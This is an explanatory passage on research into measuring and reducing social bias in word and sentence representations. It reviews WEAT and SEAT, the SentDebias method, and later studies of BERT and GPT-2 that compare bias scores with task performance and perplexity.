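A weak correlation means that an improvement in WEAT is poor evidence of an improvement in the application, but the vectors may still affect the application. They may differ too little in bias for an effect to show, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found it particularly hard to produce an even range of bias in Spanish. The vectors may also affect the application through associations that the chosen WEAT lists do not cover.

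The result also depends on the fairness measure. Suppose that two groups each receive 100 hateful tweets. For the first group, a detector flags 50 tweets, 45 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.45. For the second, it flags 150 tweets, 75 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.50 and its recall is 0.75. Both F-scores are 0.60, so comparing them would show no bias. Yet the detector wrongly flags 5 harmless tweets for the first group and 75 for the second, and misses 55 hateful tweets for the first group and 25 for the second.

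All of these tasks also involve choosing among fixed answers. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that systems that generate text could behave differently and cause other harms, such as demeaning descriptions of a group.

The choice of test data also affects results for language models. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a measure of bias in the models' internal representations correlated strongly with bias in a task when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when they calculated the internal measure on WinoBias instead.

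### From words to sentences

Models such as BERT and ELMo have no single vector for "nurse" to neutralize, because they compute a new one in each sentence. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, adapted hard debiasing to the vectors that these models produce for whole sentences. Their method, SentDebias, has four steps:

1. Choose defining sets, such as "man" and "woman", or "church", "mosque" and "synagogue".
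2. Find sentences that contain these words in Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit posts, television dialogue and spoken reviews. For each sentence, make a copy with the word's counterpart, so that "his fans walked out" also becomes "her fans walked out".
3. Run all the sentences through the model and use PCA on their vectors to find a bias subspace.
4. Subtract the projection on this subspace from every new sentence vector.

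The third step has the same pitfall as PCA on words. The formula in Liang and colleagues' text subtracts the average of all the male sentences from each male sentence, and does the same for the female ones. Taken literally, the formula removes the average gender difference before PCA can find it. The subscript in their algorithm summary instead suggests subtracting each pair's average from the two sentences in that pair, which would preserve the difference.

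Liang and colleagues left out equalizing because nobody could list all the sentence pairs to equalize. They also changed every sentence, including ones that are about gender by definition, because they had no practical way to identify the neutral ones.

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) measures bias by putting WEAT's words into simple sentences such as "This is a …" and comparing the sentence vectors. Over six gender tests, SentDebias lowered BERT's average absolute effect size from 0.354 to 0.256. Using only simple sentences to find the bias subspace lowered it to 0.298. Debiasing BERT's word vectors separately and averaging them raised it to 0.861, so debiasing individual words was not enough to remove gender bias from sentence vectors.

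Individual effect sizes changed a lot in both directions, which the average does not show. For gendered words with career and family, BERT's effect size went from 0.108 to −0.437, a stronger association than before but with the opposite sign. ELMo's results on the six tests hardly changed, averaging 0.345 before debiasing and 0.333 after.

BERT is normally fine-tuned, meaning it is trained further on data for a particular task. This changes its sentence vectors, so Liang and colleagues had to compute a new subspace for each fine-tuned model. Debiasing lowered the average effect size from 0.29 to 0.21 for a model that judged film reviews, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.22 for one that judged grammar. Accuracy on the reviews fell from 92.7% to 89.1%. The researchers warn that fine-tuning data can bring bias back, and they did not test whether any system treated people more fairly.

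### A wider survey of language models

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared SentDebias with four other methods in BERT, two related models and GPT-2, which writes text by predicting the next word. The table gives results for SentDebias before and after debiasing, with the versions that had gender removed in the last two rows.

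| Measure | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| SEAT, gender | 0.620 to 0.434 | 0.113 to 0.251 |
| SEAT, race | 0.620 to 0.612 | 0.448 to 0.421 |
| SEAT, religion | 0.492 to 0.439 | 0.376 to 0.547 |
| Stereotyped gender completions preferred | 60.3% to 59.4% | 62.7% to 56.1% |
| Perplexity | 4.5 to 4.5 | 30.2 to 65.5 |
| Average score on language tasks | 77.7 to 77.8 | 73.0 to 72.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The researchers calculated it differently for BERT and GPT-2, so the two columns are not comparable. SentDebias made GPT-2 much less likely to prefer stereotyped completions, but also more than doubled its perplexity. A model that chose at random would prefer the stereotype half the time, which is a perfect score on this test. GPT-2 may therefore look less biased partly because it became worse at predicting text.

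The SEAT results for GPT-2 are also hard to interpret, because the model showed no significant gender bias on the test before debiasing. SEAT results also vary between studies. Liang and colleagues and Meade and colleagues both ran six gender tests on the same small version of BERT, but their average scores before debiasing were 0.354 and 0.620, respectively.

Scores on the language tasks barely changed. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn what the task requires. If so, the model could also relearn gender associations that help it fit biased training data. Their survey did not test whether this happens or measure the effect on people who use the systems. Self-Debias, the method that worked best overall, prompts a model to produce biased text and then makes the words in that text less likely, without removing any direction.

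### Work from 2025 and 2026

*FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package that includes SentDebias and about eight other methods for reducing bias. For SentDebias, the user supplies a model, a list of word pairs and the number of components to remove, usually one, and can then fine-tune the model for a task.

They tested the methods on BERT with nine language tasks and, after fine-tuning, measured how strongly it associated gender with mathematics and the arts. A method labelled "emb" lowered the average WEAT score from 0.244 to 0.117. The label could mean SentDebias or another method in the package that penalizes the distance between paired words during training. Positive and negative scores cancel out in these averages. When the signs are ignored, the average falls only from 0.244 to 0.203.

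The same method lowered the average task score from 77.4 to 74.6. Almost all of the drop came from one task, rating how similar two sentences are, where the score fell from 87.9 to 55.4. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call for repeated runs and more careful tuning.

Other recent work changes the training data instead. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) continued training BERT and similar models on text in which they had balanced the genders by swapping words. They measured bias using the probabilities a model gives to words such as "he" and "she" when it fills in a blank in a sentence about an occupation. The smaller BERT model's bias score for these two words fell from 1.27 to 0.08, and performance on other tasks did not suffer.

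Earlier research also helps explain the mixed results of projection. In tests of whether one sentence implies another, removing a gender direction from BERT only after fine-tuning was ineffective, but removing it during fine-tuning as well worked better. This fits the idea that a model can relearn the association if the projection is not applied during fine-tuning.

A bias inside a model also does not always show in the text it generates. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* found that GPT-2's internal representations were more biased than its training text, but that the text it generated was not. The literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a bias score for a model's representations can change while the model's behaviour in applications stays the same.
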